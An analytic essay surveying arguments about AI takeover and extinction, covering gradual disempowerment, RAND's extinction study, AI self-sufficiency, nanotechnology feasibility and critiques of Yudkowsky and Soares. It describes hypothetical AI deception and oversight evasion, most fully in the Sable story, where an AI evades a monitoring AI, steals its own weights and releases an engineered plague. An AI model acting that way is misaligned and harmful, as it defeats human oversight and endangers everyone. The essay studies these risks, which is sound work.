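Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make an argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* that does not depend on AI seeking influence. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mainly because these systems have never been able to work without people.

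Proponents of this view use a cup of coffee to illustrate how the economy serves people. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it because customers can pay, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does the same work for less, wages shrink, and businesses have less reason to produce what people want. The economy might keep growing quickly while a growing share of it goes into building computers for AI.

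Governments also need people to serve as officials, police and soldiers and to pay taxes, so even a dictator has to keep the support of enough of the population, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and kept order with automated forces would have much less to fear from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a source such as oil and so depends less on taxpayers. Oil money doesn't always weaken citizens' influence. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. But oil can't do the work of soldiers or officials, so automation could weaken citizens more than oil has.

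They make a similar argument about culture. Beliefs that badly harmed the communities that held them have tended to disappear when those communities failed. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could create ideas and pass them on among themselves.

They argue that people would allow all this to happen because of competition. A company whose managers check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide. Hendrycks and colleagues call the same process "erosion of control". AI systems start by writing emails and later supervise departments and manage supply chains too large for any person to follow. People gradually lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Eventually, switching the systems off would cause enormous harm, as switching off the electricity grid would. Armies face the same pressure, since a force without AI could not match one that had it. Each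 decision to rely on AI saves time or money and seems sensible at the time.

Some obvious remedies would only move the problem from the economy to politics. If AI took most people's jobs and the government paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they wanted, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think the state would then gain economic power over its citizens while they lost their economic influence on it.

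These stories need fewer premises than the takeover argument. No AI has to be hostile, because every system could do what its owner asked. An AI also doesn't have to find a way to turn its intelligence into power, because people would give it that power. Whether people could stop the process in time is still an open question, and it may be harder to answer than in a takeover, because no attack would alert them.

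### What the gradual stories take for granted

Accounts of gradual disempowerment still depend on a forecast that AI will become better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, including physical work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these accounts for assuming, sometimes without saying so, that technological progress will continue without interruption.

An interruption in AI progress could make a large difference. If a machine can do 95% of a job, the person who does the other 5% may become more valuable, since one worker can now produce what twenty used to. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. If progress stopped during the first stage, people might keep their wages and influence for a long time.

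The stories also assume that nobody ends up in charge. If the owners of AI companies could still direct their systems, most people would have lost influence, but those owners would have gained it. That would be an extreme concentration of human power rather than AI systems operating outside anyone's control. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI would do too much work, too quickly, for any owner to oversee. But an owner with a truthful AI could ask it for a summary, so this answer is more convincing if the AI systems are at least somewhat misaligned, like the advisers who mislead Christiano's investors. Competition might also leave owners with little choice, because even an owner who understood everything would have limited control if slowing down meant going bankrupt.

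This forecast differs from one about nanotechnology because it concerns what AI will cost and what range of tasks it will do, and people can watch both as they change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

### Whether AI could kill everyone by known means

The gradual stories lead to extinction only indirectly, for example if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford to live. A study from RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, asked whether an AI could kill everyone deliberately. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published it in 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer then described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

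The team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use three familiar threats to cause extinction. They did not ask whether an AI would want to do this. A scenario had to kill everyone to count as a success, so the collapse of civilisation was not enough.

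Nuclear war failed this test because the team expected some people to survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

The team considered pandemics a plausible route to human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. But the researchers thought somebody could probably design a combination of diseases that would kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, which the AI would have to reach some other way.

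They concluded that people could survive an acceleration of ordinary global warming by moving, if necessary as far as the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. An AI that got factories to release enough of these gases, without international monitors noticing, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The researchers also identified four things an AI would need in any of these scenarios. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without people, because it would still need to kill the last survivors after society had collapsed. They judged that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, and that even with all four the task would be immensely difficult. On whether AI will one day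 kill everyone, Vermeer says "it is not absurd to say it could".

The team could therefore conceive of a route to extinction for two of the three threats, and neither route relied on unknown science. This is evidence against the idea that only something like nanotechnology could kill everyone. The study is less informative about the limits of far-superhuman AI, since it covered only dangers that people already recognise. It also provides little evidence about loss of control, which requires much less than extinction. A nuclear war that left a million scattered survivors would not meet RAND's standard for extinction, but the survivors would be unable to overrule an AI that still had working computers and weapons.

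The difficulty of reaching isolated communities also matters less if the AI has plenty of time. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND argued that an AI already in control of the world could take as long as it liked.

### Keeping the machines running

RAND's fourth requirement is a problem for every scenario that ends in human extinction. If everyone died tomorrow, power stations would soon stop, and so would the computers running any AI.

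In an online discussion, a reader suggested that Yudkowsky use pandemics as his example instead of nanotechnology, because people find pandemics easier to believe in. Yudkowsky answered that pandemics could not play the same part in his argument, because a superintelligence would need its own manufacturing before it made sense to kill the people keeping its computers on.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, also argues that an AI that killed everyone first would be risking its future on abilities it had never tested. Even perfect robot hands would not give it the knowledge to run a chip factory. It could practise making chips beforehand, but that would be much easier for people to detect than lying about its goals.

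*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate across the world: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. It lists them to show where people could intervene. To operate without people, an AI would have to run all five itself. A stock of spare chips and solar panels might keep a few AIs going for years, but the AIs would eventually have to make replacements.

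Cotra calls a population of AIs "self-sufficient" if it could maintain its machines and keep growing after every human had died. This would include mining quartz, turning it into silicon and etching the silicon into chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics for years, disagree about how soon AIs could become self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, but thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

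Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about the physical world. Six years before the conversation, Lee saw simple delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus. They worked well and he expected them to spread everywhere, but they are still uncommon, although the company has grown. He argues that machines wear out and can't heal as human bodies do, and that a robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth buying. Cotra thinks that robots are held back more by their control software than by their bodies. If she is right, better AI would quickly make robots more useful, including many that factories already produce.

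They also differ over knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, since chip factories cannot keep up with demand. She also expects future AI to be better at working out unfamiliar tasks by reading and experimenting.

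Neither of them has to name the technology that would make AI self-sufficient. It might be humanoid robots, more specialised machines or something closer to biology. The extinction story requires an industrial base that can repair and reproduce itself without people, and any technology that made this possible would do. Nanotechnology is one candidate, and would be unusually fast.

But a takeover that used ordinary robots instead of nanotechnology would be harder to hide. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that nanomachines could multiply unseen, whereas people could notice a robot economy and attack it before it was finished. In the essay's scenario, construction takes around a year, chip factories are the hardest part, and the AI hides the work inside a country it secretly governs. Since the robot economy would, according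 to the essay, approach the size of the world economy, hiding it for that long seems very difficult.

The AI would not need to hide anything if people built the robots themselves. Cotra expects companies to automate mines, power stations and chip factories because doing so will be profitable. A misaligned AI could then go on being useful until the work was finished. In that case, the important forecast is how completely people will automate their own industries, and Lee's doubts about robots apply to that forecast too.

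### Control while people still do the work

An AI that wanted power but had no reason to kill people could keep them as its workforce. According to the essay on robotic infrastructure, an AI could rule the world without any robots by enslaving people.

Cotra and Lee discuss an arrangement in which workers would wear cameras and earpieces and an AI would tell them what to do, so they would need no expertise. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. His first guess is that the AI would need tens of millions of workers to sustain itself, though he says the number could be in the millions or the hundreds of millions. The jobs are scattered across the world. If a vital material comes from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra thinks the number could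 eventually fall into the thousands, and she argues that a small group the AI had coerced or won over could then be enough to sustain it.

While an AI depends on millions of workers, they have some power over it because they could stop work. To use that power, they would have to agree to act together, and an AI that managed their communications could make this very difficult. In the gradual scenarios, the same systems would also supply people's food, wages and hospitals, so people would lose these by stopping work. Dictatorships depend on farmers and soldiers too, and some have lasted for decades because anyone who refused alone would have been punished without achieving anything.

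However, many dictatorships have fallen. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst governments in history relied on people, so people kept some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. The same could happen to an AI that still needed human workers, so people might regain control years after losing it. Their chances would be much worse once machines could do the workers' jobs.

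## Whether the difficulty of particular technologies must be estimated

An AI that relied on millions of human workers would need them until machines could do their jobs. How long that took would depend partly on how clever the AI was and partly on how hard the machines were to develop. Similarly, even if we know that a team of engineers is brilliant, we can't estimate how long it will take without knowing whether it is building a footbridge or a fusion reactor.

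Some researchers think that debates about advanced AI have neglected how long AIs would need to develop particular technologies, and they want forecasters to pick specific ones and estimate this. These researchers don't necessarily deny that AI could take control.

### Epoch AI's proposal

JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that the difficulty of particular technologies must be estimated in a July 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, where posts give the writers' own views rather than the organisation's. They dispute the claim that the world will fill with science-fiction technology a few years after AI takes over AI research. They quote Cotra, who argues that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two.

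Denain and Ho find half of Cotra's argument plausible, that AIs able to do AI research might well improve quickly until they far surpassed human experts. But her conclusion also requires that enough such AIs could build almost anything in a couple of years, which is true only if a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing limiting technology. Denain and Ho say that nobody knows whether it is. Some technologies are harder to build than others regardless of who builds them, as nuclear weapons are harder to make than axes.

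Epoch AI's proposed procedure has three steps:

1. Pick a technology and define it concretely. The essay's example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. Make assumptions about the AIs, such as how many there are, how fast they run and what machines they can operate. One might suppose that each AI can replace a remote worker and needs a single H100 chip to run.
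3. Estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Economists have mostly forecast the effects of AI in terms of GDP, which Denain and Ho think can miss what people most want to know. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, we wouldn't know from that figure alone whether AI could also build nanotechnology and use it to take over. Denain and Ho also give little weight to comparisons with fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. This shows that physical things can multiply that fast, but it doesn't show that robot factories could.

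Denain and Ho avoid the obvious objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by starting from a billion AIs at the level of top human experts. If researchers could show that these AIs would build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs could surely build it too.

This inference works in only one direction. Even if the researchers found that the billion experts would probably fail, a superintelligence might succeed by a method the experts would have missed. Denain and Ho think the negative result would still be useful, because it would help people see which AI capabilities they were really disagreeing about.

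However, some negative results apply to every intelligence. If a machine needs more energy than its fuel contains, no intelligence can make it run. The positive inference, from what experts could do to what smarter AIs could do, also requires that the AIs have at least the same tools, materials and freedom to work. An estimate that assumes willing governments and open factories is weak evidence of what an AI could do in hiding.

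### Exploratory engineering

Denain and Ho also consider the objection that the future is too uncertain for such estimates to be worthwhile. They reply with examples of exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out what a technology that nobody can build yet could do, and what steps people might take to build it.

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an argument that rockets could reach space. It used an equation for the speed that a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

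gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth's gravity. Liquid hydrogen burning with liquid oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket has to start out about 12 times as heavy as it ends up. That is difficult but possible, especially if the rocket drops its empty tanks. Gunpowder produces exhaust at roughly 1 kilometre per second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to start out about 73,000 times as heavy as it ended up. Air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb raise both figures. Tsiolkovsky concluded, 41 years before any rocket reached space, that a rocket could escape the Earth's gravity with liquid fuels but not with gunpowder.

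The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed geostationary communications satellites about 19 years before engineers launched one. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot. Clarke saw that three of them could relay radio, television and telephone signals almost everywhere. He was right that this was possible, but he wrongly imagined that crewed space stations would do the work.

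Freitas's artificial red blood cell is a more ambitious example. To get his figure of 236 times the oxygen, he calculated that a flawless shell a thousandth of a millimetre across could hold gas at 100,000 atmospheres, then assumed only 1,000 to leave a wide margin of safety. He also worked out how the device could draw power from glucose in the blood, and considered whether it would sink faster than a real cell.

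Tsiolkovsky's rocket needed tanks, pumps and fuels that the engineers of his time could make or nearly make, but Freitas's cell needs a way to build a flawless, microscopic diamond shell, and his calculation doesn't provide one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in their supplement to If Anyone Builds It, writing that actually building such cells is "another matter entirely".

Even a good calculation of what physics permits may be little help in predicting when people will achieve it. The same supplement praises a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written could fit into a speck of material about an eighth of a millimetre wide, using 100 atoms per bit. Feynman was right about the direction computing would take, but the storage chip in a two-terabyte memory card still holds about a fifty-seventh as much information as Feynman's speck, in roughly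 a hundred times the volume.

The method can also support far-reaching conclusions. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg took a probe design from the 1980s, added a procedure for dismantling planets, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong wondered why nobody had combined these numbers before.

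Denain and Ho admit that they selected their examples, and that the record might look much worse if all the failed attempts were visible. A fair test would start from a list of designs that engineers had analysed to this standard and count how many later worked. Such a list would be hard to compile, because people forget failures and because a design that nobody has built may be impossible or merely late. Predictions about nanotechnology have also missed their dates. According to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, Drexler gave a rough date of 2015 when writing in 1995, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

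Denain and Ho reply that showing a plausible path to a technology is easier than saying when it will exist. That is a reasonable defence of exploratory engineering, but the takeover argument also depends on timing, because if an AI needed forty years to develop a weapon, people would have that long to notice.

### How fast a power supply could copy itself

Denain and Ho know of only one public analysis that combines exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. Damon Binder, who has a doctorate in physics, has estimated how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* gives his headline result as a doubling roughly every year. That estimate uses production methods that exist or have existed. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder asks how much faster energy production could grow with better technology.

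He uses the energy payback time, which is how long a power system must run to produce the energy that went into making it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. This limits how fast an economy that runs on such panels can grow, even if nothing else does. Today's large solar installations have a payback time of about a year.

Most of the material in a modern solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's panel has to last only one year, because in a rapidly growing economy new panels would soon outnumber the old ones. It is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and robots would roll it out over the ground and staple it down. Batteries made from iron ore would store power for the night. With these batteries and transmission lines 1,000 kilometres long, the whole system would take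 about 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it.

That figure leaves out the factories. A factory usually spreads the energy cost of its own construction over decades of output, so each panel carries very little of it. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, most factories are new and have not yet made much. With Binder's numbers, the fastest possible growth rate satisfies this equation:

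10.4g + 154g² = 1

Here g is the growth rate per day. The first term is the energy that goes into the panels, lines and batteries, and the second is the energy that goes into the factories. The solution is about 0.054, or 5.4% a day, so the system doubles every 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises this to 16 days. Binder tried four versions of the system, with and without batteries and long lines. The shortest doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month, even with twelve days of delay at every link in the supply chain.

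At 16 days per doubling, capacity would grow about a thousandfold in a little over five months. This is an upper limit, not a forecast. Energy need not stop an economy from doubling in weeks, but something else might. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but robots, vehicles and computer chips could, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from first principles. Cotra and Lee also disagree most on this point. The design depends on abundant robot labour, a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and a battery catalyst that would have to last a year but has so far run for only hundreds of hours.

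Binder also calculated that the same system's payback time would fall to 3.4 days if factories used only as much energy as thermodynamics requires. A superintelligence could not go below that limit with this design, although it might find a design that needed less material.

Binder left nanotechnology out of his main estimates, but he points out that it would face some of the same limits. Nanomachines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to double. If they did everything locally, he can't rule out doubling times of several days. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* puts nanotechnology last, after AI directing human workers and autonomous robot factories. It suggests that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. On Binder's figures, solar power might reach the slower end of that range without nanotechnology.

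### Placing atoms one at a time

People have argued in most detail about nanotechnology. Its central process is mechanosynthesis, which means making molecules by pressing reactive atoms together at a chosen spot rather than mixing chemicals and letting them collide. For example, a tool might carry a pair of carbon atoms to a surface. The pair bonds to the surface while still attached to the tool, and pulling the tool away must then break the pair's bond to the tool rather than its bond to the surface. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick in place and ripping your hand away.

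In the early 2000s Freitas and Merkle began collaborating to build a factory that would work this way, using diamond and similar materials. They planned to master the basic reactions, assemble complicated structures and run the process in parallel by 2023, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

titotal looked into how far they got, and found that the collaboration's publications were all theoretical. In one of them, a simulated tool with a germanium tip failed to leave its carbon pair on a diamond surface in four attempts out of five, because pulling the pair away again took less energy than leaving it there. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and found that the same tool succeeded every time. titotal found this hard to believe but could not say for certain that it was wrong.

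Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who had criticized the idea before he joined, led the only experimental team. His team spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few poor images of its surface. The microscope's tip must be sharp at the scale of single atoms, and it is easily damaged. On silicon, researchers can often restore the tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to repair the tip on a piece of metal and then bring it back. They gave up on diamond and switched to silicon. titotal uses this as an example of a practical problem that theorists easily miss.

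Experimenters have made progress since then. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes work from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies by a team that included Freitas and Merkle. The team placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a hydrogen-covered silicon surface at four degrees above absolute zero, succeeding in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). They arranged nine pairs in an X and added new pairs to pairs already in place, producing chains of four carbon atoms.

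One of their patterns contained eight carbon atoms and took four transfers, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 70% that a researcher would complete the pattern without an error.

This makes part of titotal's account out of date, since it treated placing even one pair of carbon atoms on a surface as too hard. titotal had also found hardly any published work on the subject after 2013 and judged the research to be "fairly dead". In *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a member of the company's team explains the lack of papers differently, saying that patent applications had replaced journal articles. Someone who estimates a technology's difficulty from published papers may therefore miss much of the work.

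The structures are still a very long way from a nanofactory. The team built them on silicon rather than diamond, and the X contains 18 carbon atoms, whereas a Drexler-style gear has about 3,500 atoms. If each placement worked 93% of the time and nobody could correct mistakes, the chance of 100 successful placements in a row would be less than one in a thousand.

The same company's work also shows how theory and experiment can support each other. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Theory was little help in predicting this result, because the carbon's bonds to the tool and to the surface differed in strength by about half a percent, too little for the team's calculations to show which was stronger.

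The team then reasoned that a tool that held its carbon more tightly would remove silicon more reliably. They replaced one germanium atom in the tool with a carbon atom and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. Their calculations were too rough to predict what the first tool would do, but good enough to suggest a better one.

### How much thinking can replace

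Yudkowsky has answered doubts about nanotechnology by pointing to earlier doubts about protein folding. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and predicting the shape from the chain was an unsolved problem for decades. According to Yudkowsky, people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not solve it. He had argued only that a superintelligence could handle special cases, by choosing proteins that fold in unusually predictable ways. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of natural proteins in general, and it was far from superintelligent. Yudkowsky thinks people who doubt nanotechnology are making the same mistake in reasoning as the doubters in 2008.

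This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that something can't be computed. But AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined experimentally over roughly fifty years. No comparable archive exists for mechanosynthesis. The results from CBN Nano Technologies come from only hundreds of operations, and an AI that needed more data would have to get it from a laboratory.

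In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler says he thinks AI has removed the obstacle that held up his 1981 plan for forty years. The plan was to start with designed proteins, which would hold reactive molecules in position and help build better machines. But he writes that the chain of developments still needed "remains long" and includes several more generations of materials and devices. He also thinks people can largely leave nanotechnology out of their thinking about AI for now, because more ordinary advances in robotics, manufacturing and automated research have broadly similar implications.

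Yudkowsky and Soares expect the problem to be mostly one of thinking, but they accept that experiments take time. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to their book, they describe a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes. The shopper finishes only 2.5 times as fast. The general formula is:

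speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Here w is the share of the original time spent on steps that can't be sped up, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. If waiting for experiments takes up a tenth of the time in a research project, an AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as people can finish the project at most ten times as fast.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a clever enough AI would spend less time waiting for test results. It might find the answer in existing data, replace a slow test with many quick ones, or run several tests together and separate the results afterwards. It might also prepare for several possible answers and skip the test. Human engineers already do some of this with space probes. They can't easily send a second probe, so they think for a long time beforehand and fit in as many instruments as they can.

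Their historical examples are less decisive. Einstein published general relativity in 1915, and astronomers first tested it on new data during a 1919 eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that careful thinkers could tell before then that the theory was right, since it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. But astronomers had spent many decades measuring that orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, in which researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years because their methods had improved so much. The project still took 13 years, two fewer than planned.

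titotal expects experiments to remain the bottleneck. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for most materials, so physicists use approximations, and these become expensive quickly. With one common method, the computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system ten times as large takes a thousand times as long. The best simulations can occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks. Afterwards somebody still has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment went wrong.

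Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, challenged titotal in the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. He argued that the question was whether a million superintelligences could develop nanotechnology in a few years, not how fast human research was moving. He guessed that they had about a 50% chance, while titotal guessed that they would fail. Both were about 95% confident or more that a self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is physically possible, although titotal had no idea how much more impressive it could be. They disagreed sharply about machines built from diamond-like materials, with Kokotajlo at around 80% and titotal at 10% or less.

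Kokotajlo reasoned that nobody knows even roughly how many experiments the work would take. If the answer lies somewhere between a thousand and a billion, and each tenfold step is equally likely, AIs that could run a million experiments would have a 50% chance of success. He admitted that his own 50% was little more than a guess, and said the same of titotal's numbers.

Much of their remaining disagreement was about cooperation rather than chemistry. Kokotajlo imagined superintelligences with an obedient nation working for them, and thought they might build an automated laboratory in a year or two. titotal doubted that a million superintelligences would cooperate, and expected that someone in that nation would warn everyone else.

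### A proof and some proteins

Two results from late 2026 give some idea of what AI can do with and without a laboratory. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science (*Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). That is about 880,000 hours of work, or a century for a single agent working nonstop. A computer checked the proof, so the agents never had to wait for an experiment.

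The 88 hours may not include all the thinking behind the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins that bind to chosen targets. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). The researchers had to make and test the proteins to find out which ones worked.

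A success rate of 11% can be enough when tests are cheap. If each design had an independent 11% chance of working, a laboratory that tested 40 at once would have about a 99% chance of finding a working design in one round. Yudkowsky and Soares have this way of saving time in mind when they say that thinking can make up for slow experiments.

It would help less with a machine that had 20 new parts. If each part had an 11% chance of working, the chance that all 20 would work on the first attempt would be practically zero. The AI would have to test the parts separately and then together, and each round would take time. Binding to a target is also a much simpler job than moving atoms around or building another machine.

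Neither result measures what far-superhuman AI could do. Later models may well design proteins that nearly always work, and success in mathematics doesn't show that an AI could develop a factory just as quickly. But the protein tests show why the number of rounds of experiments matters. An AI that could develop nanotechnology in three rounds might finish before anyone understood what it was doing. If it needed three thousand, people would have much longer to catch it, unless they were already building the laboratories and robots it needed.

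## The objection that an argument without specifics cannot be tested

As AI models improve, people can count how many rounds of experiments the models need to design a working machine. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument offers nothing similar to check, because a theory that predicts only how everything will end cannot be tested before the end. The three critics run Mechanize, an AI company that aims to automate human work. They would lose a great deal if governments stopped the development of more powerful AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, but their objection could still be correct.

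They ask for a theory that already has some evidence behind it and makes predictions about the AI systems that come before superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for a hostile superintelligence as evidence. Without "testable predictions about earlier systems", they write, a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that in practice no observation could count against it. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easily developers would get them to act friendly, but have always answered that their theory was compatible with the new evidence.

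Most of the essay is about whether AI would have hostile goals, but the objection applies equally to the claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity by some means. No experiment can rule out every means an AI might find, even though one can show that a particular tool fails to place carbon atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares protect their argument from titotal's doubts about nanobots by not specifying the technology, but this also gives critics less to test.

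### Evidence that both theories predict

An observation supports one theory over another only if the first theory made it more probable. The rule for revising the odds is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation on theory A / probability of the observation on theory B)

Suppose someone gives the pessimists' theory a 20% chance of being right, and a new AI model then behaves well for a year. If good behavior had a 99% probability under the optimists' theory and a 90% probability under the pessimists' theory, the chance that the pessimists are right falls only to about 18.5%. If it had a 30% probability under the pessimists' theory, the chance falls to about 7%.

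Much of the dispute is about which of these numbers is right. Barnett and colleagues think the pessimists' theory would "most naturally predict" that people catch AI systems plotting against them, but millions of people use these systems every day and rarely catch them doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers train a chatbot until it says friendly things, so its friendliness reveals little about what it would do with more power.

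The essay compares this answer to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Kindness and a poisoning plot both predict cookies, but the poisoning theory is absurd because people have worked with many colleagues, and hardly any were poisoners. Nobody has a comparable record for far-superhuman AI, so the two sides start with very different estimates of the risk, and a year of good behaviour may do little to bring them closer together.

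The optimists have a similar problem. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. But Yudkowsky and Soares can also accept that such fixes work on AI too weak to resist them, so the record is less useful for deciding whether the fixes would keep working on far-superhuman AI.

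### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares do give specifics in the middle part of their book, a story about a fictional AI called Sable that takes over the world. According to SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable has a humanlike long-term memory, performs better when it runs on more machines at once, and reasons in lists of numbers rather than words. Its developer, Galvanic, runs it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to see if it can solve some famous math problems. According to a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, if each list of numbers were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think the same thoughts.

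The blogger Scott Alexander summarises what happens next in *Book Review* (2025). Galvanic has told Sable not to improve itself and has a smaller AI watching it, but during the run Sable starts thinking in a way that the smaller AI cannot follow. Sable arranges for its new aims to carry over into the weaker version that Galvanic sells to the public. Copies of that version steal Sable's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and pay for computers with stolen cryptocurrency. Sable then releases a virus that seems like a mild cold but, a month later, gives people an average of twelve different cancers. Desperate for cures, people give Sable enormous computing power and let AI replace the workers they have lost. Sable eventually becomes superintelligent and no longer needs people. Nanotechnology appears only near the end, when people already depend on Sable.

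In the Lawfare review, Kraus objects that Sable overcomes a series of obstacles, any of which could have stopped it. Researchers might have discovered its plans if they had been alarmed that it was thinking in an unfamiliar language. Better security at Galvanic might have kept it from stealing its own weights, and better security at biological laboratories might have prevented the plague.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that Sable would have tried something else. That is a fair reply about the plague, since an AI that could not get into a laboratory might still make people depend on it in other ways. It is less convincing about the theft of the weights, because many different plans require an AI to run somewhere its developer cannot see, and preventing the theft would block all of them.

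Kraus also complains that the rest of the world barely reacts to AI in the story. No country has meaningful AI regulation, hundreds of companies adopt Sable without question, and intelligence agencies that detect its cyberattacks blame human hackers. The plague lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus expects that job losses, deepfake scams and other visible harms would have alarmed people long before an AI as capable as Sable existed. This criticism matters more than the ones about particular obstacles because an alert society would hinder almost any plan. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book's online supplement that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus thinks it would take a whole book to assess that claim.

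### Too vague or too detailed

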